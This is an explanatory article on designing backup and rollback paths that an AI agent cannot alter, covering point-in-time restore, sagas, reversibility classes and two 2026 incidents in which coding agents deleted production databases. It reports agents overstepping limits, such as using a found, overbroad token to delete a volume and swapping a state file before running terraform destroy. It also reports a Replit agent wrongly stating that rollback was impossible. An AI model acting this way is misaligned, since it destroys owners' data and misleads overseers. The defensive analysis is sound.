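# Rollback and backup outside an AI agent's control

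## What a rollback path outside the agent's control is

A rollback path is outside an AI agent's control when nothing the agent can do will alter or disable it. A rollback returns a computer system to an earlier state, and a backup is a copy of data kept in case the original is lost. Administrators have long used both to recover from broken disks, faulty software and human error. AI agents can also cause data loss. An agent is a language model that acts through tools, such as a shell (a program that runs typed commands), a database client or a cloud provider's management interface. People give agents these tools to change files, databases and servers, but the same permissions often let an agent delete both the originals and the copies needed to restore them.

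### How an agent acts

A language model by itself produces only text. Anthropic's *How tool use works*, part of the developer documentation for the Claude models, explains how that text leads to actions even though the model "never runs anything on its own". A developer describes the available operations and the format of their inputs. The model then writes a structured request, such as the name of a database tool and a query to run. A program runs the query and adds the result to the conversation. This cycle repeats until the model gives a final answer or stops for some other reason. The program that runs the model and executes its requests is called the harness.

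When the harness passes a query on, the database checks the permissions of a principal, meaning an identity to which a system grants permissions, such as a user, a role or a token. If the harness connects with the owner's login, the database treats the query as the owner's. Sharing of this kind is common. *Local LLM Agents as Vulnerable Runtimes* (2026), an audit of agent programs that people install on their own computers, describes them as running with the full privileges of whoever launches them, stored passwords and API keys included. (An API key is a string of characters that admits a program to an online service.)

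### The control surface

The control surface is everything the agent can change or call. The list of tools in the agent's settings is a poor guide to it, because the agent can usually reach the same result in several ways. *AuthorityLens* (Chen, Jing and colleagues, 2026) lists 599 outcomes, such as deleting a file outside the project folder, and identifies which principals could bring about each one in 13 configurations of three coding agents. One agent, OpenCode, has a Plan mode that bars its main agent from ordinary file editing. OpenCode could still reach the same 537 outcomes in Plan mode as in the unrestricted Build mode, without any action by the user, because Plan mode kept the shell. Google's Gemini CLI removes the shell in its Plan mode, where the count fell from 552 to 76.

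In OpenAI's Codex, approval steps mainly affect whether the agent can act alone. When Chen and colleagues compared its settings, full access added only two outcomes to the 597 that the approval modes allowed, but it let the agent produce 279 outcomes alone that had required a second principal, either a human or a reviewing model. These figures measure which outcomes are possible, not how often they occur. Possibility is the more useful measure for backups because a single deletion is enough to lose one.

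The control surface also includes credentials that nobody gave the agent. Many agents accept "skills", packages of instructions and scripts that extend what they can do. *How Your Credentials Are Leaked by LLM Agent Skills* (2026) points out that skills running on the user's machine gain access to its environment variables and to configuration files where developers keep cloud passwords, with no separate grant for each credential. GitGuardian's *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* reports that 6,943 machines compromised in one attack on software suppliers held 294,842 copies of 33,185 distinct secrets, or about 42 copies per machine. GitGuardian sells tools for finding secrets, and machines that an attacker has already reached are not a random sample, but the figures suggest that stored credentials are common.

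A sandbox, which confines what a program can touch, only partly closes this gap. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, the sandbox around shell commands is off by default, and Anthropic notes that the agent's file tools run outside it, under separate permission rules. When the sandbox is on, commands can by default write only to the working folder and a few other places, but Anthropic says their default read access covers the entire computer except certain denied directories. Users can add credential files to the denied list. If they don't, a command may read a token and, if the network rules allow it, use the token to delete something on a remote server. The AI Incident Database's *Railway API* page dates the PocketOS deletion to 24 April 2026. In that deletion, the agent used a token with account-wide access that it had found on the user's machine, according to Abdelwahab's account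 for the hosting company, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*.

### The three parts of a rollback path

In an invented example, a small online shop keeps its orders, customers and prices in one database at a cloud provider. An agent administers the database: it adds columns, removes test records and speeds up slow queries. The provider saves a snapshot every night and keeps it for 30 days. A script in the shop's code repository restores a chosen snapshot, and the owner has the login needed to run it. One morning, while removing test records, the agent deletes the table of real orders.

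The owner now needs a stored earlier state (the snapshots), the authority to restore it (the login) and a procedure for restoring it (the script). If any one of these is lost, the owner can't roll back.

The obvious way for the agent to make the stored state unusable is to delete the snapshots, which it can do in this shop because the role that administers the database also covers its snapshots. The agent could also cut the retention period from 30 days to one to save money, or switch off a nightly job that keeps raising errors. These changes are less noticeable because nothing goes missing that day and the good copies expire later. *Security Guidelines for Storage Infrastructure* (Chandramouli and Hibbard, 2026), a draft from the US standards institute NIST, describes a deliberate version in which an attacker who cannot reach the existing copies interferes with the backup process, waits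 until the remaining copies are too old to be useful, and then attacks the live data.

Snapshots can also survive but be unusable. The agent might change the owner's password while routinely replacing credentials, remove the owner's role, or delete the key that decrypts the snapshots. Letting the agent start a restore is also dangerous, because a restore overwrites current data. *Checkpoints and Rollbacks*, the documentation for Replit's platform for building software with an agent, warns that a rollback removes all changes made after the chosen point. The agent could therefore erase this morning's orders by restoring last night's snapshot.

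The recovery script sits in a repository that the agent edits. An edit could point it at the test database, and a sensible change to the database's structure could break it, so a shop owner who has never run the script has no good reason to rely on it. *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (2026), which deals with agents that modify themselves, calls for a tested recovery procedure instead of an informal instruction to go back. The package it describes may include the old configuration, the versions of tools and interfaces, and any migration steps that the older data needs.

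An agent can do all of this by mistake while tidying up. An attacker could also deliberately steer it into the same actions by hiding instructions in a customer review that the agent later reads. The same controls apply in both cases, but an attacker will look for gaps that an agent would otherwise hit only by accident.

To put the path outside the agent's control, the owner has to move all three parts. The copies could go to a second cloud account, with a login kept off the agent's machine and a script that the agent cannot edit. For storage in general, Chandramouli and Hibbard similarly recommend that servers and clients be unable to change their own data protection settings, and that a very small group hold the recovery copies under credentials used for nothing else. They were concerned with stolen administrator passwords, but their reasoning also applies to an agent that runs on an administrator's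 password. Telling the agent in its instructions to leave the backups alone is not enough, because this may influence the model's output but does not remove any of the agent's permissions.

### Deterministic restores

A rollback is deterministic when a fixed procedure performs it and no model decides what to restore or how. Restoring the same snapshot to the same target then gives the same result, so the owner can rehearse on a spare machine and expect the real restore to go the same way. In IT Brew's *How reversible is an agentic mistake?*, Avinash Rajeev of the consultancy PwC gives similar reasons for recommending scripts over agents for critical changes. A script uses specified credentials and known steps, and it can write an "undo file" that records the original state or the exact inverse operation.

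Repeatability is one reason to keep the model out of the rollback. Vanlightly gives another in *Remediation*, arguing that the errors that led an agent to do damage also corrupt its attempts at repair. An agent that mistakes a failed command for a successful one has a false record of where the files are, and it will plan the repair from that record. A model can still help, for example by searching logs for the minute when the orders vanished, as long as a person or a fixed rule then picks the snapshot.

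A deterministic procedure can still restore the wrong state, or only part of the right one. If the agent garbled the shop's prices on Monday and deleted the orders on Wednesday, restoring Tuesday's snapshot brings back the orders but also the garbled prices. *Recoverability as a System Primitive for Long-Horizon AI Agents* (2026) makes the general point that a technically consistent snapshot may contain a document that failed its checks or an outdated plan, so choosing a state is a separate task from restoring it.

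Partial restores can cause subtler problems. *Safe to Resume?* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a coding agent that removes malware from a project, scans the result and records a pass. A recovery then restores the files from before the clean-up but keeps the record of the pass. The agent may now release the infected project as verified, although nobody forged anything and each piece came back exactly as saved.

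### Snapshots, backups, version histories and checkpoints

Product names blur the differences between these copies, and the differences decide what an agent can destroy.

A snapshot is a copy of a system's stored state at one moment, often kept in the same system. To save space, many snapshots hold only the data that differs from a base. Chandramouli and Hibbard note that if the base is unavailable, these snapshots are often unusable. For some kinds of snapshot, the base is the live data itself, so an agent that destroys the live data may make the snapshots unusable without altering them.

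A backup copies data to a separate set of storage devices, some of which may be offline. This protects the data from a failed disk, but not from an agent whose credentials reach both the original and the backup.

A version history, such as the one Git keeps for source code, records successive changes to files. It covers only what someone has committed to it, which in the shop means the website's code and not the orders. If the history is on the agent's own machine, a shell command can delete it. A copy on a server offers more protection, provided that the agent's login there cannot rewrite or remove old versions.

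An agent checkpoint is a saved state of the agent's run. Wu and colleagues examined 12 systems that make checkpoints and sorted them by what they restore. Some save only the conversation and task progress, not files. Others save the project's files, but generally not running programs or files elsewhere on the machine. The broadest save a whole virtual machine, including its memory. Even these leave out remote services, mailboxes and payment systems, which stay as they are when the agent is restored to an earlier state. The shop's database runs at the cloud provider, so even a complete checkpoint of the agent's machine would not include the shop's orders.

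### Undo buttons in the agent's own tool

Many agent products offer an undo command that relies on such checkpoints, but it often covers less than users might expect. Claude Code saves a checkpoint at every user prompt, but Anthropic states that it tracks only edits made with the agent's file tools. It misses files that shell commands change or delete, and the edits of most subagents (helper agents that the main one starts). By default, the saved files are deleted about 30 days after the session last stored one. Anthropic tells users not to use the feature as a replacement for version control. A Replit checkpoint includes the database, but a rollback leaves the database unchanged unless the user selects it. The production database, which real customers use, needs a separate point-in-time restore.

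Whether a rollback path is independent of the agent depends on where the copies are stored and whose permissions protect them. Google's *Checkpointing*, the documentation for Gemini CLI's undo feature, states that the feature is off by default and stores all checkpoint data on the user's own machine. An unsandboxed shell command with the user's permissions can delete that data along with the project. An undo feature could look the same to the user but be independent if the vendor kept the copies on its own servers and refused any deletion request made by the agent or with a credential the agent could reach.

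### Three separate questions

After an agent destroys data, people tend to ask whether it can be recovered. That question combines three separate ones that need different evidence.

The only way to confirm that an earlier state exists is to check the storage, because a model's statement about it can be wrong. In the Replit deletion of July 2025, the agent said a rollback was impossible, but Vanlightly recounts that the user ran one and got the data back.

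The agent's permissions determine whether it could have destroyed that state. Recovering the data proves only that a copy existed, because the agent may have been able to delete the copy but never tried.

Restoring the state doesn't repair all the harm. In the shop, last night's snapshot brings back yesterday's orders but not those that customers placed and paid for this morning. It also can't recall the cancellation emails that went out when the orders vanished. An executive of the data-security company Rubrik told IT Brew that one-way transactions such as bank transfers are harder to undo, even with a product built to rewind what agents do. Some of these effects allow compensation, a new action that offsets the old one, such as a refund, but others can't be offset. *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* recommends identifying the irreversible actions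 before switching a modified agent on, and putting stricter controls on them, because no stored copy can undo them.

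## Theory: what can be restored, what can only be compensated, and what is lost

A database is one of the easier things to restore after an agent damages it, because it already logs its own changes. Payments, emails and disclosures reach people and systems that a restore doesn't affect. Researchers worked out most of the theory for both cases decades before AI agents, mainly to deal with crashes.

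### Point-in-time restore

A nightly snapshot can only return the shop's database to the previous night, but a point-in-time restore can return it to a chosen minute because it combines a base copy with a log of the changes made since. The manual for PostgreSQL, an open-source database, describes the procedure in the chapter *Continuous Archiving and Point-in-Time Recovery (PITR)*.

PostgreSQL records every change to its data files in a write-ahead log, and the log entry reaches the disk before the change does. The log exists mainly so that the server can replay the latest entries after a crash and make the database consistent again. To use the log for backup too, an administrator periodically copies the data files and copies each piece of the log to other storage before the server recycles it. The server can keep changing the data files during the copy, because replaying the log corrects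 any inconsistency.

The manual gives the example of someone who drops an important table at 5:15 p.m. on Tuesday and notices at noon on Wednesday. The administrator stops the server and, if there is room, sets the current files aside, since they may contain log entries that nobody has copied yet. The administrator then puts the base copy in their place, sets a stopping point of 5:14 p.m., and starts the server, which reapplies the logged changes in order up to that time. The administrator checks the result before letting users back in, and repeats the procedure if the stopping point was wrong.

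The log must be continuous from the start of the base copy, and the stopping point must come after the base copy was complete. PostgreSQL's method restores all the databases on the server together and can't restore a single table. Replay doesn't reapply changes to configuration files that people edit by hand, including the one that controls who may connect. If the base copy includes that file, the restore brings back the version from the time of the copy. So an agent's changes to the access rules survive the restore if the agent made them before the base copy, or if the file is kept somewhere the restore doesn't replace.

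Finding the right moment to restore to can take several attempts. The PostgreSQL manual recommends stopping at a time or at a restore point named in advance, because no tool accurately identifies the exact transaction. After each restore, PostgreSQL starts a new "timeline", a numbered branch of the log, so that new work doesn't overwrite the original log and it's safe to try again. An administrator who restores to Tuesday can still return to Wednesday morning if the archived log survives.

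### Recovery point and recovery time

The recovery point is how much recent work a restore loses, measured in time. The recovery time is how long the restore takes. Both depend on choices the owner makes before anything goes wrong.

AWS's *Backup and recovery for Amazon RDS* says that Amazon's managed database service typically makes a base copy daily and copies the log to separate storage every five minutes. Customers can restore to any second within a retention period of up to 35 days, except roughly the last five minutes. If an agent destroys the server and its disk at 10:04, and the service last copied the log at 10:00, the shop loses four minutes of orders. The worst case is about five minutes, plus the time the copying takes.

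That bound assumes the copying works. PostgreSQL normally copies a piece of log only when it is full, at 16 MB, so a quiet database may leave recent work uncopied for a long time unless the administrator sets a time limit. A limit of about a minute is reasonable, according to the manual. An administrator, or an agent with the same rights, could also stop the copying on a running server by changing one setting. The database would keep serving customers while the recovery point grew from minutes to days. AWS gives a recovery point of 5 to 30 minutes for copies sent to another region, so moving copies further from the agent may also mean losing some recent work.

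The five-minute figure covers only the log entries that are lost with the server. Suppose instead that the agent deletes the orders table at 10:00, the server keeps running, and nobody notices until 11:30. The log is complete, so a restore to 9:59 recovers every order placed by then. It also discards 90 minutes of legitimate work, such as new customer accounts and price changes. The owner can avoid some of this loss by restoring to a second server and copying only the lost table back, but must then reconcile it with everything that has changed since.

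For the recovery time, take a base copy of 600 GB that the storage can deliver at 200 MB per second:

600,000 MB ÷ 200 MB per second = 3,000 seconds = 50 minutes

Replaying the log adds another 20 minutes if the database has written 60 GB of log since the base copy and replays it at 50 MB per second. More frequent base copies shorten the replay but not the first 50 minutes. Someone also has to choose the moment to restore to and inspect the result, and a wrong choice could add another 70 minutes.

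### How long to keep old states

Some damage goes unnoticed for much longer than 90 minutes. Suppose the agent corrupts the shop's prices on day 0, the provider keeps seven days of history, and the owner notices on day 9. The oldest state still available is from day 2 and already contains the bad prices, so no restore can bring the good ones back.

The general condition follows from comparing two dates. Let *R* be the retention period, *D* the delay before anyone notices the damage, and *B* the time needed to begin the restore, including finding the right moment and getting the login. If the damage happens at time *t*, the last good state expires at *t* + *R*. The restore begins at *t* + *D* + *B*. The good state must still exist by then, so:

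*R* > *D* + *B*

If a service keeps backups for seven days and the owner needs one day to begin a restore, they have to notice the damage within six days. AWS's maximum retention of 35 days extends that to 34.

This assumes that the system can rebuild any state younger than *R*. An owner who manages base copies by hand needs a longer period, because replay only runs forward and must start from a copy made before the damage. Suppose the owner makes a base copy every week and deletes each one after seven days. If damage occurs six days after a copy is made, that copy will be deleted a day later. The owner should therefore add the interval between copies to the right-hand side, here at least a week, and keep the log for the same period. *B* can be much shorter if the owner can extend the retention period as soon as something looks wrong, before anyone knows which moment to restore.

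*D* is the hardest term to estimate. Customers will report missing orders within hours, but a small pricing error may stay hidden until the quarterly accounts. An attacker can choose *D* and, as Chandramouli and Hibbard warn, wait for the good copies to expire. No fixed period of retention defeats an attacker who can stay hidden indefinitely, but a longer one forces the attacker to stay hidden longer, provided the agent can't shorten the retention period.

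### Sagas and compensation

A point-in-time restore discards every change made after the chosen moment. When other people have been working with the same data, it may be better to reverse one action and leave the rest alone. *SAGAS* (Garcia-Molina and Salem, 1987) describes a method for this, originally developed for database transactions that run for hours.

A transaction is a group of operations that the database treats as a unit, so that either all of them take effect or none do. The database usually locks the data involved until the transaction ends, which means that a long transaction holds everyone else up. Garcia-Molina and Salem proposed splitting it into a "saga", a series of short transactions *T*₁ to *T*ₙ that each become final immediately. Each one except the last has a compensating transaction *C* that offsets it. The system then guarantees that one of two sequences will run:

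*T*₁, *T*₂, …, *T*ₙ

or

*T*₁, *T*₂, …, *T*ⱼ, *C*ⱼ, …, *C*₂, *C*₁

Garcia-Molina and Salem give the example of an airline booking. Suppose a flight has 40 reservations, a saga adds one, and another customer then adds one, making 42. Resetting the count to 40 would erase the other customer's booking, so the compensation subtracts one and leaves 41. They describe this as undoing the action "from a semantic point of view", since the database doesn't necessarily return to its earlier state. Other transactions can also read a saga's unfinished work and act on it. A traveller who found the flight full while the saga held the last seat may have booked elsewhere, and cancelling the saga's reservation doesn't undo that other booking.

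After a crash, a database can undo an ordinary transaction using the old values in its log, but undoing a saga also requires working code for every compensating transaction *C*. Garcia-Molina and Salem therefore want the system to store that code as reliably as the data. An agent that can edit the shop's refund script can break compensation, just as it could break a restore by editing the recovery script.

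The compensating code may also contain a bug. Running it again will probably produce the same error, and the saga can then neither finish nor be reversed. Garcia-Molina and Salem suggest keeping an alternative version of the code, or having a programmer repair it, which they call inelegant but practical. Their guarantee therefore holds only if each compensation eventually succeeds. Sometimes finishing the remaining steps is better than reversing the completed ones, as when a bank is halfway through paying interest on its accounts. Finishing needs no compensation, but every remaining step has to succeed after enough retries.

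Some actions cannot be compensated, and Garcia-Molina and Salem give the example of firing a missile. They suggest compensating for a letter by sending a second one that explains the problem, and for a cheque by telling the bank to stop payment. The second letter may repair most of the harm, but the recipient has still read the first.

Agents make sagas harder to write because they choose their steps as they go. In *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (Perera, Hapuarachchi and colleagues, 2026), the harness logs each tool call. If a task fails and neither a retry nor an alternative tool helps, the system works backwards through the log and calls the tool paired with each completed action. To reverse a flight booking, it calls the cancellation tool with the confirmation reference from the booking. Fixed code determines the order, but the system may use a model to find the paired tool if the developers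 haven't declared one.

RAC's weak point is that when it finds no compensation for a tool, it assumes that the tool has no side effects. Perera and colleagues acknowledge that this is a simplification. A rollback could then finish without an error even though the agent had sent an email. For damage control, it is safer to assume that such a tool does have side effects.

*Agentic Transaction* (Sun, Wang and Li, 2026) applies the same ideas to whole agent tasks. An agent's changes become visible only after checks succeed. If the checks fail, "recoverable effects are rolled back or compensated". The paper's formal definition also requires that no invalid side effects remain. A system can't meet that requirement once it has sent an invalid email, so it would have to hold each email until the checks are complete.

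### Idempotency keys

Compensation often means asking another company's system to do something, and its reply may not arrive. Suppose the shop's agent requests a €40 refund and the connection drops. *EP Bounded Capabilities* (2026), a draft internet protocol, calls this an indeterminate outcome, meaning that the program that made the request cannot prove whether the refund happened. The customer may get two refunds if the agent tries again, or none if it gives up.

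An operation is idempotent if repeating it changes nothing further. Setting a price to €20 is idempotent, but issuing a €40 refund isn't. An idempotency key makes the refund idempotent too. The caller creates a unique identifier for the refund and sends it with every attempt. The payment service stores the identifier with the result, and if the same identifier arrives again, it returns the stored result without paying again. Sun and colleagues include these keys among the safeguards for agent skills, together with a log that records each action before it happens.

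The service has to store each key for as long as a retry might arrive, and the caller has to send the same key with each retry. An agent can easily fail to send the same key after a rollback. If the rollback returns the agent's records to a time before the refund, the agent may create a new key for the same refund, and the service will pay again. The harness should therefore keep the keys somewhere the rollback doesn't affect.

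A key prevents a duplicate payment but doesn't reverse the first one. *Action Remedy Receipts for Consequential Agent Effects* (Schrock, 2026), another draft protocol, treats every remedy as a new action with its own identifier, authority and result, and leaves the record of the original action unchanged. The shop therefore needs different keys for a charge and its refund, and an auditor can later find records of both the charge and the refund.

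### The output-commit problem

Research on crash recovery encountered the problem of external effects early. *A Survey of Rollback-Recovery Protocols in Message-Passing Systems* (Elnozahy, Alvisi and colleagues, 2002) reviews methods for programs that run on several machines and exchange messages. Each program saves checkpoints to storage that survives a crash, and restarts from one of them afterwards. These methods can't roll back the outside world. In the survey's examples, a printer can't unprint a character, and a cash machine can't recover the money it has dispensed.

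The survey uses a standard test, under which recovery is correct if the system's internal state agrees with what outsiders saw before the failure. If a cash machine pays out €100 and the bank's computer restarts from a checkpoint made before the withdrawal, the account still shows the €100, though the customer has the cash. To prevent this, the system must make sure that it can recover the state behind a message before sending it, a requirement that Elnozahy and colleagues call the output-commit problem. The solution is to delay every message until the necessary records are safely stored. A customer may also be unable to repeat a request, so a common approach is to save each request before processing it.

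Messages between programs cause a related problem. Suppose the shop sends an order to a warehouse, and the owner then restores the shop to a time before the order. The warehouse now has an order that the shop has no record of sending. If the warehouse runs under the same recovery system, it has to be rolled back too, and so may any program it has sent messages to since. In the worst case, which researchers call the domino effect, every program returns to its starting point. Coordinated checkpoints prevent this, but the shop can't coordinate checkpoints with an independent supplier, so it has to cancel the order instead.

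This theory deals with crashes, which are a different kind of failure from an agent's mistakes. Crash recovery aims to return to the latest state and honour whatever the system has already sent, whereas after a mistake the owner wants to return to a time before the wrong action, which may also be before a message that followed from it. Saving the state behind a cancellation email ensures that the shop has a record of sending it, but the email is still wrong. The system can either hold the email until someone has checked the change that caused it, or send it at once, in which case the owner accepts that it is final. Holding a message until a crash-safe record is saved may take a fraction of a second, while holding it for a person to check may take hours.

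Some recovery methods replay a program from a checkpoint, using a log of every event whose outcome could have been different. An agent's model is one source of such events, because the same conversation can produce a different tool call the second time. To reproduce a run, a harness must therefore store the model's responses and reuse them. If it restarts the model from a checkpoint without them, the model may take actions that don't match emails the agent has already sent.

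### Five classes of reversibility

*Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) combines these distinctions in a scale for individual tool calls. It sets three requirements for exact restoration. Someone must have recorded the full earlier state, in a version history or a copy made before the action. The principal must already have the authority to write it back without another person's help. No outsider can have seen, received or acted on the changed state. An audit log can meet the first requirement while the other two remain unmet.

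| Class | Meaning | Suggested rule for the agent |
|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | Nothing changes outside the call | Act alone |
| R1, restorable | The action meets all three requirements | Act, then notify |
| R2, compensable | A known further action reaches an accepted equivalent at a bounded cost | Ask, or stay within an approved budget |
| R3, hard to recover | Recovery needs a person, an outside process or unbounded effort; includes changes to access, credentials and availability | Ask each time |
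| R4, irreversible | Disclosure, unrecoverable destruction, or another effect that nobody can recall or compensate | Never act alone |

If an action has several effects, the worst one determines its class. An action the classifier doesn't recognise counts as R4, a cautious default that RAC lacks.

A file edit is R1 if the harness saved the old version, the principal can write it back and the file stayed private. Without the saved version, the old text may be gone for good and the edit becomes R4. An edit to a public web page may also be R4, because visitors can read it before anyone restores the page. Restoring even a private file can erase a colleague's later work, as Waghmare and Sufi's trials confirmed.

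A mistaken charge that the shop can refund is R2 if the customer accepts the refund as equivalent and the shop knows what it will cost. Waghmare and Sufi warn that a refund alone doesn't show that the consequences are bounded. For example, the charge may have overdrawn the customer's account and caused a bank fee. A refund paid by mistake is harder to classify, but it fits R3 better because the shop depends on the customer or the bank to return the money.

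Revoking an access right counts as R3, even if an administrator can restore it with one command. The person who lost access may have missed urgent work in the meantime, and if the agent revoked the administrator's access, the administrator has also lost the authority to restore it. Waghmare and Sufi acknowledge that R3 combines recovery that needs a person with changes to access of any kind. R3 is therefore too broad to indicate much about how long recovery will take.

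A published secret is R4 because deleting the post doesn't remove copies that readers have made. The owner should still replace an exposed password at once to limit further use, though this doesn't undo the disclosure. Notifications are less clear. Under the scale, a deliberate message to outsiders is R4, but a notification that another change happens to trigger doesn't affect that change's class. An agent's edit could therefore be R1 even though the system emailed a hundred customers about it. An owner who cares about those emails should use the stricter class.

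The second requirement causes a problem for rollback paths deliberately kept outside the agent's control. If only the owner can restore the orders table, the agent needs another person's help to undo a deletion, so deleting the table is R3 for the agent. Giving the agent the restore login would change the classification to R1 but make the shop less safe. The classes describe what the principal can undo, so an owner assessing how well the shop is protected should ask what they can undo with their own authority.

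### The form of a guarantee

A guarantee that the theory supports has to specify the state, the moments it can be restored to, how long each stays available, who can restore it, and which failures the guarantee assumes. "We have backups" is too vague to test. For the shop, a testable guarantee might read: "The owner can restore the orders database to any second between 30 days and five minutes ago, within two hours, using a login that the agent can't reach. This holds if the second cloud account survives and the log copies have no gaps."

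Naming the state to be restored also shows what the restore leaves out. The orders database doesn't include the agent's own notes, so an agent that recorded a wrong price in its notes could write it back after a successful restore. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) surveys 435 works related to agents that keep information between tasks. It counts an item of this information as recoverable only if the data derived from it and the decisions it affected can be rolled back too. It finds that research pays more attention to storing and retrieving such information than to recovering it.

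The assumptions about failure need the most care. Elnozahy and colleagues assume that a failed program stops, and exclude programs that behave arbitrarily. But a mistaken agent keeps running with valid credentials, and an attacker may be directing it. The guarantee should therefore assume that the agent will do the most harmful thing its control surface allows. A guarantee that holds under that assumption covers both mistakes and attacks. It still depends on the provider, the storage and the people who hold the restore login, and it fails if any of them fails at the same time as the original data.

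For external effects, the owner can only guarantee what happens before release. For example, the shop could guarantee that each customer email is held for at least 15 minutes after the agent writes it, and that the owner can delete it during that time.

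## Incident reports: how agents destroyed data and what came back

Published accounts of two incidents from 2026, at PocketOS and DataTalks.Club, give enough detail to reconstruct what happened step by step. In both, an agent deleted the production database, and every recent backup disappeared from the owner's view. In each case, the cloud provider later restored the data from a copy the owner couldn't reach.

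### PocketOS: one request to a cloud provider

PocketOS makes software for car rental businesses and kept its database at Railway, a cloud hosting company. Its founder, Jeremy Crane, described the deletion in a post on X, *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* (2026). He posted it on Saturday 25 April and wrote that the deletion happened "yesterday afternoon", which was Friday 24 April.

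The agent was built into the code editor Cursor and ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. PC Gamer quotes Crane as saying it was doing a routine task in a test environment when it hit a "credential mismatch". The agent tried to fix this by deleting a Railway volume, the virtual disk that holds a service's data. It searched for a token that would allow the deletion and, according to a summary on bubbles.town, found one in a file unrelated to the task. PocketOS had created that token to add and remove web domains from the command line.

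The agent then sent a single request to Railway's API, the interface other programs use to give Railway instructions. The request contained the token, the command `volumeDelete` and the volume's identifier. Railway's system immediately deleted the volume, which held the production database, with no confirmation step. Crane says the deletion took nine seconds.

According to Crane, the deletion also erased the backups. gu-log's *9 Seconds to Wipe Production* (2026), which retells the post, explains that Railway stored a volume's backups inside the same volume. One sentence in Railway's documentation warned that "wiping a volume deletes all backups". PocketOS's newest usable backup was three months old.

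Within ten minutes, Crane publicly tagged Railway's chief executive to raise the alarm. Railway first indicated that it could recover neither the database nor any backup, according to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026). On 27 April, Crane announced that Railway had recovered the data. Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* reports a 30-hour outage, but PocketOS was without its recent data for longer, since at least two days passed between the deletion and Crane's announcement. The provider wrongly ruled out a recovery in this case, as the model had in the Replit case.

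### Where the two accounts differ

Crane and Railway agree about the request, the token and the eventual recovery, but differ on what happened to the backups. Crane wrote that the call deleted them all. Abdelwahab, writing for Railway, says the old API route performed a cascading delete, which also removes whatever belongs to the deleted item, and that this made the backups "look unavailable" in Railway's interface. Railway also keeps what it calls disaster backups for every customer at another site, in case hardware fails or a datacentre is lost.

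Abdelwahab says PocketOS has all its data back, but not which of these copies the restored database came from. If the volume's own backups survived, the deletion had only hidden them from the customer, and Crane was wrong about the storage. If Railway used a disaster backup, the volume's backups may have been lost as Crane described. Knowing which copy Railway used would also help other customers judge how much recent work they might lose in a similar case, because the two kinds of backup may run on different schedules.

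They also explain the token differently. Crane writes that PocketOS would never have stored it if they had known that a token made for routine domain work could delete production volumes. Abdelwahab points out that Railway offers tokens limited to one project or one environment within it, and that this token had the widest access available. But he concedes that the token creation process didn't make the choice obvious, and that the easiest route produced a token with more access than the work needed. Both accounts suggest that whoever stored the token didn't know what it could do.

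Each side had a commercial reason to stress the other's part in the failure. Crane blamed "systemic failures" at two vendors, Cursor and Railway. Abdelwahab wrote that the API had treated the request like any other authenticated request from a program. Tom's Hardware had seen no statement from Cursor or Anthropic when it reported the recovery, so Crane's post is the main source for what the agent did before it sent the request.

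Railway has since added a two-day grace period to volume deletions made through its API. In *Any changes to protect database backups from volume delete?*, sungkhum raised the case on Railway's forum, and a reply on the company's behalf explained that deletions through the dashboard already had this grace period. Abdelwahab adds that Railway also delays deleting the backups themselves.

A two-day grace period would have been enough for Crane, who noticed within minutes. An owner who leaves on Friday afternoon and finds the damage on Monday morning may be too late, because the period would have ended on Sunday. Abdelwahab also doesn't say in the post whether someone holding the same token could shorten the period.

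### DataTalks.Club: an old state file

DataTalks.Club's online course platform held two and a half years of homework, projects and leaderboard entries. In *How I Dropped Our Production Database*, Grigorev (2026) describes losing all of it on the night of 26 February 2026 while moving a different website to AWS with Claude Code.

Alexey Grigorev managed the platform's servers with Terraform, a tool that creates and removes cloud resources to match a written description. Terraform lists the resources it manages in a state file. Without that file, it has no record of what exists and will try to build everything again. The command `terraform destroy` removes every resource listed in the state file.

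The trouble began when Grigorev combined the new website with the setup that ran the course platform, although Claude had suggested keeping them separate. Combining them would save perhaps $5 to $10 a month, but it meant that commands intended for the new site could also affect the platform.

At about 10 p.m., Grigorev let the agent run Terraform on a new computer, forgetting that the state file was still on the old one. Terraform showed a long list of resources to create. Grigorev asked why, learned that Terraform had no record of the existing resources, and cancelled the run, but it had already created some duplicates. He told the agent to identify the new resources with AWS's command-line tool and delete only those.

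While the agent was deleting duplicates, Grigorev copied the Terraform folder from the old computer, including its state file, and pointed the agent to it for comparison. The agent unpacked the folder and, without Grigorev noticing, replaced the current state file with the old one, which listed the entire course platform. The agent then wrote that it could not finish the job with the AWS tool and would run `terraform destroy` instead, because this would be "cleaner and simpler". Grigorev thought this made sense, since Terraform had created the duplicates, and didn't stop it.

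Grigorev had therefore approved removing duplicates and allowed the destroy command, but had never approved the swap of state files, which determined what the command would destroy. The command also ran with automatic approval, so Terraform did not wait for a person to confirm the list of removals. At about 11 p.m. the command removed the database, the private network around it and the servers that ran the platform.

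AWS took a snapshot of the database every night at 2 a.m., but Grigorev could find none in the AWS console. The event log showed that AWS had made the latest one, yet clicking on the entry opened nothing. Grigorev opened a support ticket around midnight, then added about 10% to the bill by upgrading to a higher level of support for a faster reply. AWS's staff replied after about 40 minutes. They confirmed that the deletion request had covered the database and all its snapshots, but they could see one snapshot that Grigorev couldn't.

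The database was still not restored after a phone call of 40 to 60 minutes, and the support engineer passed the case to an internal team. About a day after the deletion, the missing snapshot appeared in the console and Grigorev rebuilt the database from it. One table, which stored course answers, held 1,943,200 rows.

Judging by that number, a great deal came back, but Grigorev gives no row count from before the deletion, so we can't tell whether everything did. If AWS restored the snapshot from 2 a.m. on the 26th, it was 21 hours old when the agent destroyed the database, and anything students submitted that day would be missing. Grigorev reports that all the homework assignments were visible and mentions no gaps.

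Grigorev accepts the blame and no longer lets agents run Terraform commands. Grigorev now reads each plan and runs it personally. Some backups now exist outside Terraform, so a destroy command won't delete them. Deletion protection is on in both Terraform and AWS, though Grigorev notes that someone could still disable it from the command line and delete the database. Every night, a script builds a new database from the latest backup and counts the rows in one table to check that the backup loads, which Grigorev had not fully tested before the incident.

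### Copies that only the provider could restore

In both cases the surviving copy was safe from the agent because only the provider's staff could restore it. But neither owner had a complete rollback path, because they couldn't start the restore themselves and didn't know how old the copy would be or whether it existed. Both first had to get the provider's attention, Crane by going public and Grigorev by paying for faster support.

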